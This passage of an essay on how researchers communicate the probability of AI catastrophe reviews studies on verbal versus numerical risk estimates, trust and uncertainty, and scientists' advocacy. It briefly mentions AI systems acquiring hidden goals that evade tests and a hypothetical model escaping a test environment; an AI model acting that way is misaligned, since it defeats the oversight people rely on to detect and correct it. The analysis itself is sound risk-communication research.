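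Official bodies also define these words differently. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ways of presenting the US intelligence agencies' scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5–20%. A 15% risk is therefore "very unlikely" on that scale but not on the IPCC's. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three other scales, on which "likely" starts at 66% for the IPCC and the European Food Safety Authority but at 60% for NATO.

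People understand a probability word better when the number appears next to it. In the study covering 24 countries, adding the number doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words, numbers and both together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers worked better than words alone, and so did the combination. Someone who wants to call AI catastrophe "unlikely" should therefore add the figure.

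### Should experts give numbers at all?

Many experts would rather not give a numerical probability. In 2007, the US intelligence agencies explained in an estimate on Iraq that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". This objection, known as false precision, applies more strongly to AI catastrophe because nobody has a track record of forecasting it. A researcher who says 10% may be unable to explain why the figure isn't 6% or 17%.

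People can also come to treat an assumed number as a scientific finding. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) traces how this happened with a figure for human extinction. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction when modeling how much weight to give future generations, and did not present the figure as a measurement. The Global Priorities Project, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, later wrote that the review had "suggested" the figure, and called it an "estimate" in a large pull-quote. *The Atlantic* then told its readers that an extinction event was over five times likelier to kill them than a car crash. After a critic pointed out the mistake, the group published a correction and the magazine changed its article.

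An annual risk of 0.1% adds up to about 9.5% over a century, so the made-up figure looks like a typical p(doom). A reader who saw the two side by side could easily think that each independently confirmed the other.

The main argument for stating probabilities as numbers is that words hide disagreement. In *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Baruch Fischhoff retells a story from Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis. In 1951, Kent's board agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". When he asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Similarly, an AI researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 20% and one who puts it at 0.001% could both sign a statement calling it unlikely but worth preventing.

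Leaving out the number also makes listeners guess it from the speaker's tone. In October 2005, Fischhoff and his colleagues surveyed experts before a meeting about bird flu. Most of the public health experts gave around a 10% chance that the virus would start spreading efficiently between people within three years. The technology experts gave higher figures. Fischhoff thinks they had probably noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed the probability must be high. But the health experts expected the virus to kill about 15% of those it infected, so a 10% chance was enough to worry them. Similarly, if an AI researcher sounds terrified and gives no figure, listeners may assume the researcher puts the chance of disaster at, say, 70%.

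Fischhoff replies to the charge of false precision that decision-makers who don't get a number have to guess how strong the evidence is. He also points out that experts who give numbers can be scored over many forecasts, though not on extinction. On balance, uncertainty about the exact figure is a reason to round it and give a range, and the Stern episode is a reason to say where the figure came from. Neither is a good reason to withhold a figure that the speaker uses to decide what to do. A speaker who has no such figure shouldn't make one up because an interviewer wants it.

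### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A speaker might fear that a range sounds evasive. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiments on this, which involved 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others saw the figure with a range, and a third group saw it with a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

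On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two was small enough to be chance. Trust in the report's writers was practically the same with no mention of uncertainty (4.55) and with a range (4.58), but fell to 4.19 with the vague sentence. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments, they found that a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence by 0.55. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but it also didn't make readers notice any uncertainty.

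The team also ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions about the unemployment rate. Some saw 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in it or in the statisticians.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10–34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no clear effect on trust in its source. A vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in its source by 0.12 points.

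Their second study is closer to the AI case because it included a forecast. British participants read that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week, and some also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not detectably lower trust. The vague sentence again lowered trust in the number, though not in its source. Kerr and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which forecasting deaths as a range reduced general trust in scientists, so the evidence is mixed.

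Admitting uncertainty is also unlikely to raise trust in the speaker. Kerr and colleagues never found that it did. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies found no effect in either direction. But admitting uncertainty may help later, if the estimate changes. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, told 800 people that a health authority had found no link between a vaccine and heart inflammation, and then that the finding had changed. Admitting uncertainty at the start protected the authority against a loss of trust. Anyone who gives a p(doom) now will almost certainly revise it, so admitting uncertainty now could help protect trust in them when they do.

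These results apply only partly to AI. Most of the 28 studies used fictitious communicators, whom nobody suspected of selling a product. The studies also used modest ranges, whereas an honest range for AI catastrophe might run from 1% to 40%. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* suggests that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. The uncertainty in a p(doom) is also almost entirely deep, subjective and hard to put into numbers, and Schneider and colleagues note in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022) that little is known about how to communicate uncertainty of this kind.

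Admitting that experts disagree may hurt credibility more than admitting gaps in knowledge. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), which reviewed 43 articles, found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement had a negative effect of 0.12. Both effects are tiny. A researcher who hid the disagreement over AI to avoid the second would lose far more credibility when a listener learned that experts such as Yann LeCun disagree.

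### The one-in-ten aeroplane

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* suggested that Evan Hubinger's September 2026 estimate of more than 10% caused an uproar because people outside AI labs understand such numbers differently. Researchers in the labs may say 10% mainly to express how unsure they are about a technology with no precedent. People outside hear something like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe.

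People outside the field are mostly right to take a researcher's 10% estimate literally. A researcher who believes that the chance of disaster is 10% should take it as seriously as a 10% chance calculated from crash statistics. If the researcher only means "I'm very unsure", they shouldn't say 10%, just as someone who has no idea shouldn't say 50%.

Uncertainty of this kind does matter when the risk is repeated. Suppose every flight of a new aircraft model has an independent 10% chance of crashing. Over ten flights, the chance of at least one crash is 65%. Now suppose instead that the design has a 20% chance of being defective, and that each flight has a 50% chance of crashing if it is and no chance if it isn't. A passenger on the first flight still faces a 10% risk, but the chance of at least one crash in ten flights is only about 20%, because the design is probably sound. The first few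 flights would also provide strong evidence of whether the design is defective.

Many p(doom) estimates resemble the second case. The researcher thinks the danger is large only if misalignment is a deep problem, and doesn't know whether it is or whether engineers will solve it. This kind of uncertainty doesn't make the first passengers any safer, and with extinction everyone is on the first flight. But it makes an inspection before takeoff much more valuable, because an inspection can find a defect but can't prevent pure bad luck.

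The comparison is weaker in other respects. Boeing's head of safety would have test results that other engineers could check, while Hubinger's estimate is a judgment that many experts reject. Passengers can also take another plane, but nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe, which makes the AI risk harder to justify. However, some people expect AI to cure diseases, and a dying patient might reasonably accept a drug with a 10% chance of killing them. The probability alone doesn't settle whether to build the technology, but anyone who wants to go ahead needs a strong justification.

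Some listeners will instead dismiss the risk. Sandman argues that people find it hard to keep in mind that something is both awful and unlikely, so they focus on one and dismiss the other. Which one they focus on depends largely on how upsetting they find the risk. He compares a hazard that kills 50 scattered people a year with one that has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 within a decade. The expected number of deaths is the same, but people will probably tolerate the first and certainly not the second. He also thinks they round "extremely unlikely" down to "impossible". So a person who hears 10% and one who hears 1 in 15 million may disagree about whether the risk is worth discussing.

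### Rewriting "my p(doom) is 10%"

Most of these misunderstandings have the same remedy, which is to say more than the number. An imaginary researcher whose p(doom) is 10% might put it like this at the end of 2026:

> I think there is about a 10% chance, or 1 in 10, that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control by the end of 2036. I'd say 13% if governments don't agree on strict limits, and 3% if they do. This is my own judgment, not a calculation. My main reasons are that training can give AI systems goals nobody intended, and that our tests can miss them. Other experts give figures from nearly zero to nearly 100%. A year of new evidence could move my estimate to anywhere between 5% and 30%. It would go down if we could reliably detect hidden goals in today's systems, and up if systems that passed our tests turned out to have them.

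The first sentence gives the outcome and the period. Fischhoff uses weather forecasts to show why the outcome matters. People have a good feeling for what 70% means, but many don't know whether a 70% chance of rain means rain for 70% of the time, rain over 70% of the area, or a 70% chance of any measurable rain at the weather station. In the United States, it means the last. The outcome is much vaguer in an estimate of the chance of "doom".

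A listener can convert a 10% risk over ten years into a yearly risk. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through one year safely is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895, so the yearly risk is about 1.05%. This is slightly more than 1% because a catastrophe can happen in a later year only if none has happened before. The researcher may well think that most of the risk comes after AI systems can improve themselves. In that case 1.05% is only an average, and getting through 2027 without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

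The conditional estimates have to be consistent with the overall estimate. This researcher thinks there is a 30% chance of strict limits, and puts the risk at 3% with them and 13% without them. The overall risk is therefore 10% (0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 13%). A campaigner who quoted only the 13%, or a company that quoted only the 3%, would be quoting accurately but misleading people about the overall estimate.

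The range around a p(doom) estimate describes how far the researcher expects new evidence to move the estimate. This needs explaining because the range around an unemployment figure means something different: it shows the uncertainty in measuring a true number of unemployed people, whereas the researcher has no true p(doom) in their head to measure. A speaker who means something else by the range, such as the spread of colleagues' opinions, should say so.

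Having to say what would change an estimate also tests whether the speaker has thought it through. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 10%, gives a safety test an 80% chance of going well, and would lower the estimate to 6% if it did. A bad result must then raise the estimate to 26%, because 80% of 6% plus 20% of 26% is 10%. If the researcher would stay at 10% after a bad result, the estimate should already be below 10%. A speaker who can imagine evidence that would raise the figure but none that would lower it is probably not reporting an estimate.

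The whole statement takes about a minute to read aloud, so it won't fit in a headline. Journalists will most likely quote only the first sentence, so that sentence has to include the outcome and the time period.

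## Whom do people believe about AI risk, and why?

Few people who hear that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe can check the figure, so they have to decide whether to believe the person who gave it. Psychologists have studied such decisions since the 1950s, and risk researchers later applied their work to nuclear power, food and medicines. There is much less research on AI, and almost none of it concerns extinction.

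### Competence and honesty

People find a source credible when they think it is both competent (able to know the answer) and honest (willing to give it). They judge the two separately. For example, a patient may think a surgeon is brilliant and still suspect that the surgeon recommends operations for the fee.

*A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reviews surveys on whom people trust about risks and why. Researchers have linked trust to more than a dozen qualities, from fairness to predictability, but statistical analyses usually reduce the list to two or three. People trust sources who know the subject, care about the public's safety and are open about what they know. They tend to see both doctors and industry representatives as knowledgeable, but only doctors as caring and open.

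American opinion of AI scientists follows a similar pattern. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used national surveys to compare how people see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents rated each field on 13 qualities using a five-point scale. The table gives some of the averages; higher scores are always more favourable.

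| Quality | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Sharing the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Taking responsibility for mistakes | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| Preventing fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 |

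AI scientists scored only 0.26 points below scientists in general on competence, but 0.59 points below them on trustworthiness and 0.52 on shared values. They scored almost as well as scientists in general on preventing fraud, so people don't seem to think AI research is unusually dishonest. People seem to doubt that AI scientists share their values and that they can foresee the results of their work. An AI researcher who responds to public distrust by displaying more technical knowledge probably isn't addressing these doubts.

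The published averages don't separate university professors from company engineers, and some respondents may have been thinking of technology billionaires. A professor who warns about AI may therefore start with more trust than the table suggests. But distrust can spread from one member of a profession to the rest. In one of Eiser and White's experiments, people who read that a doctor had wrongly judged a situation to be safe lost trust in that doctor and, to a lesser extent, in doctors generally.

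### Shared values and past performance

Timothy Earle, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher distinguish trust from confidence. In their account, people trust someone who seems to share their values and have confidence in someone or something that has performed well before. An airline passenger can be confident of landing safely without having any opinion about the airline's values. A parent who leaves a child with a new babysitter has no past performance to go on, so the parent has to judge what kind of person the babysitter is.

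Someone who hears a p(doom) estimate is in much the same position as the parent, since not even superforecasters have a track record on questions about 2100. If Earle and his colleagues are right, listeners will rely mostly on whether the speaker seems to share their values, and one of AI scientists' lowest scores was on shared values.

Listeners can infer something about a speaker's values from a warning. If a researcher says that AI might kill everyone and then goes back to making it more powerful, many people will think the researcher has very strange priorities. The researcher may have a good reason, such as believing that someone more careless would otherwise build it first. But if the researcher doesn't explain that reason, giving an honest estimate could make listeners trust them less.

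### Do people rely on trust when they lack knowledge?

Trust seems likely to matter most when people can't judge a hazard themselves. Someone taking a new drug, for example, has to trust the manufacturer. Siegrist and Cvetkovich appeared to confirm this in 2000. They asked 90 students about 25 hazards and found that trust in the authorities was associated with lower perceived risk only for hazards the students felt they knew little about.

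The finding became influential, but it failed a large replication. *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024) put almost the same questions to 1,070 people in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, about a longer list of 33 hazards. People again saw less risk where they trusted the authorities more, but this time the link was slightly stronger for hazards they felt they knew well. When trust was one standard deviation higher, perceived risk was 0.18 standard deviations lower if people felt knowledgeable and 0.15 lower if they didn't.

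Pauer and colleagues suggest that people depend on trust when they lack control. In their data, trust was more closely linked to perceived risk when people felt they had less control over a hazard than they wanted. Ordinary people can do very little about AI catastrophe, but the finding may not apply to it. AI was not among the hazards studied, and the difference appeared only for hazards that people often encountered in their own lives, whereas nobody has encountered an AI catastrophe. The difference was also small (0.13 against 0.10), and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

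The replication also doesn't show that people who know little about a hazard can do without trust. Its participants rated their confidence in the authorities that regulate each hazard, but they weren't asked to judge a claim from a named speaker. The review *Public perception of risk* distinguishes relying on others to control risks from relying on them to say how large the risks are. Someone who can't assess the argument for misalignment may still have to trust a speaker, ignore the subject or go by instinct. Pauer and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that they will always trust the speaker.

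### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that technological and social changes were systematically destroying trust, and that conflicts over risk were not due to public ignorance or irrationality. As evidence that trust is fragile, he reported a study in which people read 45 pieces of news about how a nuclear power plant was run and said how each would affect their trust in its managers. Eiser and White reanalysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7 and found that bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while good news raised it by 3.07.

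Slovic's explanation was partly that bad news is easier to notice. An accident or a lie is a definite event, while a day of safe operation at a nuclear plant is hardly an event. Similarly, a newspaper can report that an AI company's model escaped from a test environment, but it won't report every day that passes without an escape.

However, many of Slovic's participants probably disliked nuclear power already, and people accept news more readily when it fits what they believe. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, tested this by surveying 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect overall. But people with clear views, for or against, mostly interpreted the news in line with them. Only people in the middle gave bad news extra weight that their prior attitudes couldn't explain.

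Eiser and White describe a more direct test, in which participants read about the same kinds of good and bad events in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry. Participants viewed the pharmaceutical industry less negatively. Bad news had more effect for the nuclear industry, but good news had more effect for the pharmaceutical industry. Real disasters can also change opinion less than one might expect. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes strongly predicted their later ones.

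So Slovic's claim holds mainly for sources that people already dislike or have no firm view about. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected the opposite. Most people are therefore inclined to believe negative claims about AI, which makes it hard for AI companies to reassure them.

A negative attitude to AI may also make warnings about it easier to believe. Siegrist and Cvetkovich found in 2001 that people were more likely to trust a message saying that a food colouring was harmful than one saying that it was safe. In later experiments by White and others, this was true only of people who already had a negative attitude to food colourings, and good news tended to have more effect when the additive was a vitamin. If most Americans see AI more as they see a food colouring than a vitamin, they will believe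 an alarming p(doom) more readily than a reassuring one, regardless of which estimate is better.

Trust also depends on how openly people handle their mistakes. White and Eiser had participants read about eight events at a nuclear plant, which varied in whether the managers detected a danger, whether they were right about it, and whether they were open with the public. Trust fell steeply only when managers missed a real danger and covered it up. It fell much less when they admitted the mistake, even though the mistake had released toxic material. Trust rose when managers shut the plant and warned residents because of a warning system that turned out to be faulty. Eiser and White call these results preliminary, and they tested only single events, so listeners who forgive one false alarm might still stop paying attention after several.

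The same experimenters found that good policies raised trust in a plant's managers more than single good deeds did, presumably because a policy affects what managers do on many future occasions. An AI company would probably gain more trust by giving outside inspectors permanent access than by publicising one decision to delay a product.

### Americans fear AI and distrust the people who build it

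The Quinnipiac University Poll that found 73% of Americans concerned about a threat to human survival also asked about trust in the leaders of AI companies. It found that 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none, and only 3% trusted them a lot. Based on these totals, the share of Americans who are both concerned and distrustful could be anywhere from 47% to 73%.

Many people who distrust AI leaders still don't dismiss the danger of an AI catastrophe, even though those leaders are among the best-known people to have warned of it. When another question in the poll offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Some of these people may have been worried about their jobs, but their answers would be hard to explain if the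 public thought the warnings were all hype.

One explanation is that people believe the warning but distrust the person giving it. They may also have heard it from scientists, journalists or friends, or worked it out for themselves. Friends may matter more than communicators realise. In Eiser and White's postal survey on the risks of mobile phones, respondents put a lot of trust in friends and family, even though on average they thought they knew more about the subject than their peers did. The researchers suspect that people were reporting how much they trust their friends in general, rather than on this subject. Some of Quinnipiac's respondents may likewise have been reporting how much they like technology executives.

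Another explanation is that people fear AI because they distrust its makers. A dangerous technology is more frightening in the hands of someone careless or greedy. Two other results from the poll fit this explanation: more people worried about humans misusing AI than about autonomous agents, and 86% wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But both results could have other causes. The people who worry about misuse may have criminals in mind, and people can want independent inspections of a company they trust. Most airline passengers, for example, presumably trust the airline and still want its planes inspected.

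Fear could also cause distrust. People who come to fear a technology after losing work to it, for example, may then stop trusting the companies that sell it. Or a general dislike of AI may lead people to report both.

It's also possible for a warning to cause fear and distrust at the same time. Imagine a listener who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous and a 50% chance that a certain speaker is reliable. The listener assumes that a reliable speaker would warn only if the danger were real and that an unreliable one would warn in any case. There are then three ways in which the listener could come to hear a warning:

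| Speaker and danger | Chance, including that the speaker warns |
|---|---|
| Reliable speaker, real danger | 5% |
| Unreliable speaker, real danger | 5% |
| Unreliable speaker, no real danger | 45% |

These add up to 55%. After hearing the warning, the listener should raise the chance of danger from 10% to about 18% (10 out of 55) and lower the chance that the speaker is reliable from 50% to about 9% (5 out of 55). If the listener had started out thinking the danger was 50% likely, the warning would be less surprising, so the chance that the speaker is reliable would fall only to 33%.

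People seem to revise their opinions of claims and speakers together. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning from and about scientists* that messages about the scientific consensus on climate change shape how people see both climate change and climate scientists. A sceptic who hears a high p(doom) may therefore conclude mainly that the speaker is unreliable, and take the speaker's next warning less seriously.

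### What the polls can't separate

Testing these explanations would require at least knowing whether people who trust AI leaders are less afraid, and even a correlation would not show which caused which. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) criticizes the whole field for relying mostly on surveys, which reveal little about causes. He also concludes that how much trust matters depends on the hazard and the group of people, so results on nuclear power may not carry over to AI.

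The Quinnipiac question is also vague about what people would trust AI leaders to do. Someone who trusts an executive to tell the truth about a danger but not to control it might answer "not so much", and so might someone who thinks the executive exaggerates the danger but would handle a real emergency well.

A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey gives a small clue about how trust in science, as distinct from trust in companies, relates to views of AI risk. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48.6% of 2,519 American adults surveyed in October 2025 rated AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories. The share was 52.9% among those with a low regard for science as a source of knowledge and guidance, 44.4% in the middle group and 48.4% among those with a high regard.

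Perceived benefit varied much more than perceived risk. Among people with a high regard for science, 36.6% put AI in the top two categories of benefit, compared with 18.0% of those with a low regard. This may partly be because the measure of regard for science includes a belief that science and technology benefit society. Still, people who defer to scientists were about as worried as people who don't. The difference would probably be clearer if worry about AI came mainly from believing scientists' warnings. But the survey asked about risk of any kind, so people may have been thinking of scams or unemployment rather than extinction.

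Neither survey shows that the 74% are mistaken. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, question the habit of treating low public trust as a deficit. If the leaders of AI companies deserve little trust, a campaign that made people trust them more would leave the public worse at judging what they say. A communicator should want listeners to trust reliable speakers and distrust unreliable ones, and an average trust score can't measure whether they do.

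### Experiments that change the messenger

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested how much the speaker matters by attributing the same claims about AI's effect on the environment to either a scientist or a journalist. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Each text was either positive, saying for example that AI saves energy, or negative, saying that it uses as much electricity as whole countries.

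People's expectations depended heavily on what the text claimed. On a scale from −100 to 100, where higher numbers mean a better effect on the environment, the positive text raised expectations by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from a journalist. The negative text lowered them by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The choice of messenger detectably affected only one of the many outcomes, how much people preferred a fridge with AI, and with so many comparisons that result could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier study of home heating choices, in which four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness did equally well.

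People may still care who gives a p(doom), despite this result. The journalist in the experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientists, and neither messenger was selling AI or campaigning against it. The texts also contained facts and reasons that readers could weigh for themselves, whereas readers given only "10%" can judge it only by who said it. Even so, the result suggests that communicators might do better to spend their time on what the message says than on finding the perfect spokesperson.

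A Chinese experiment from April 2026 compared AI companies with other sources of information about AI risk, which is the comparison most relevant to the charge of hype. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes how 635 adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post on the social network Weibo about a risk of AI. The post was attributed to one of six sources: an AI, scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. Participants rated how credible the information was, and reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading.

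Zhang's public record contains the raw answers and the design but no findings, so it doesn't yet show whether readers found AI companies less believable than scientists. Even a full analysis will be limited, because each source had only about 106 readers, enough to reliably detect a difference of around 0.4 standard deviations but not a smaller one. The design also varied whether the risk was "visible" or "invisible", not whether it was everyday harm or extinction. And Chinese readers may regard governments and companies quite differently than American readers do.

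No published experiment appears to have varied who gives an estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI, so claims that the public would listen if the right person spoke are guesses. Researchers could test them fairly easily by attributing one sentence, such as "there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100", at random to a university scientist, an AI executive, a campaigner, a superforecaster or an international panel. A sixth group would see no estimate. Participants would then give their own probability and rate the speaker's competence and honesty separately. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups would take about 390 people in each, or roughly 2,400 in all.

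### A source with nothing to sell

If people doubt the motives of AI companies, one remedy is a source without a commercial stake. The most prominent attempt is the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and its dangers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, and its organisers modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The 2025 edition had 96 contributing experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The experts have no affiliation with industry and have full control over the content.

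The report is useful to a communicator partly because it separates harms that AI already causes, such as scams and fake intimate images, from risks for which the evidence is only partial, rather than reducing everything to one alarming number. It puts loss of control in the second group and says that experts' predictions about it differ widely. Someone who cites the report can therefore show that the danger is a serious subject of scientific study, but can't claim that an international panel has endorsed a p(doom) of 10%.

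No published poll seems to have asked people whether they trust the report, or even whether they have heard of it. The 86% of Americans who want independent safety standards may not agree on who counts as independent. The report's links to governments could make people trust it less, since Eiser and White found that national governments are among the less trusted sources of information about risks. Critics could also accuse the report of advocacy, even though it has no product to promote, because Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

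Climate science shows that having little to sell doesn't guarantee wide trust. When Walter and colleagues combined their 13 ratings into one score, American liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did on the five-point scale. The gap for AI scientists was only 0.28 points in 2025. The Wisconsin survey also found almost no party difference in how risky people thought AI was for society. An international panel on AI therefore has a chance to address both parties before they divide over it, although both currently rate AI scientists rather poorly.

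## Does campaigning for a policy make a warning less credible?

Academics, campaigners and former company staff may have nothing to sell, but they often warn about AI because they want governments to act. A listener may suspect that they chose a policy first and then looked for an alarming risk estimate to support it.

How fair this suspicion is depends on what the speaker has done. "There is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100" states a risk. "Governments should stop companies from training larger systems" recommends a policy. Someone who puts "murder" instead of "blackmail" in a video title to get more clicks is choosing words to mobilise people. People often do all three at once, but a listener can accept the estimate and reject the policy. The choice of words may be harmless or dishonest, depending on what it hides.

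### Should someone who states a risk also recommend a policy?

Two researchers who both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% could still campaign on opposite sides of a proposed two-year pause in AI development. One might expect the pause to cut the risk to 6% because safety research would catch up, while the other might expect it to raise the risk to 12% because only careful companies would comply. Someone who says "The risk is 10%, so we must pause" therefore also needs to argue that a pause would reduce the risk, and listeners may not notice if that argument is missing.

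*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) uses four roles for scientists that the political scientist Roger Pielke described in 2007. A pure scientist only publishes findings. A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as a senator's question about how likely a catastrophe is. An honest broker lays out several options, such as a pause, a licensing scheme and a liability law, and explains what each would do. An issue advocate argues for one of them.

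The argument against campaigning for a policy is that people listen to scientists because they seem impartial, and scientists who take sides damage that reputation for everyone in their field. Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* cites American polls in which the share of people with a great deal of confidence in scientists fell from 39% in 2020 to 23% in 2023. In 2024, 88% of Democrats expressed confidence in scientists, compared with 66% of Republicans. These polls don't show that advocacy was to blame, since the pandemic and bitter fights over how to handle it happened in the same years. Pielke is also criticizing scientific institutions, which speak for thousands of members who may disagree, whereas a researcher who supports a pause speaks only for themselves.

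The usual reply is that staying silent on policy is also a choice. If everyone who understands the danger declines to say what should be done, people who understand it less or who profit from carrying on will decide. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, list other arguments on this side, including that science can't be free of values and that a scientist who protests shows how urgent the problem is. Neutrality can also mislead people. According to *Narratives of hope and concern*, many climate scientists have censored themselves in public while being extremely worried, so their calm tone was poor evidence about the climate.

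This reply shows that silence has consequences, but it doesn't justify mixing estimates with recommendations. A researcher can finish giving an estimate before saying which policy they favour and why. Listeners who dislike the policy can then still use the estimate.

### What happened when scientists took sides

In the best-known experiment on this question, run in the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson and one of his Facebook posts, which promoted an interview he had given about climate change. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes six versions of the post, ranging from only a finding, that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million, to a demand for a specific policy. In versions between these two, he discussed the risks and benefits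 of several policies or urged action without naming a specific policy.

Dr Wilson's credibility held up in almost every version, including one in which he wanted to limit emissions from coal power plants. It fell slightly only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in the scientific community did not noticeably decline either. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that the researchers concluded climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate.

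The experiment tested advocacy under favorable conditions. In *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, published in The Conversation, one of the researchers notes that participants never saw the interview itself, that none of the posts was openly partisan, and that Dr Wilson was an older white man who looked as many people expect a scientist to look. Conservatives rated him lower whether or not he advocated. In a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to take them as "a green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

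The nuclear result suggests that the choice of policy matters more than the act of recommending one. The same group tested this with 2,453 Americans in 2015, in a study published as *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). It used a newspaper opinion piece by Dr Wilson on one of four dangers. The piece described the danger alone, with a mild proposal, or with a controversial one. For flu, the mild proposal was a law requiring signs about hand washing, and the controversial one was a law requiring every American to get a yearly flu shot.

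The table shows how much each proposal changed his credibility on an eight-point scale, compared with describing the danger alone. Beall, Myers and colleagues published these corrected figures in *Correction* (2019) after finding errors in their data.

| Danger | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
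| Climate change | +0.30 | −0.01 |

The four changes larger than 0.25 are statistically clear, and the others could easily be due to chance. Three of those four are gains in credibility, and the fourth is a drop when Dr Wilson supported compulsory flu shots.

Beall and colleagues also asked readers what they thought the writer's motives were. Readers who thought he wanted to persuade people to act did not trust him less, and on flu and climate change they trusted him slightly more. Readers who thought he wanted to promote himself trusted him less on all four topics. These are correlations, so some readers may have disliked him first and assumed bad motives afterwards. But if the pattern holds for AI, people who warn about catastrophic risk should lose much more trust by seeming to promote themselves than by seeming to persuade, so accusations of hype should hurt them more than accusations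 of advocacy.

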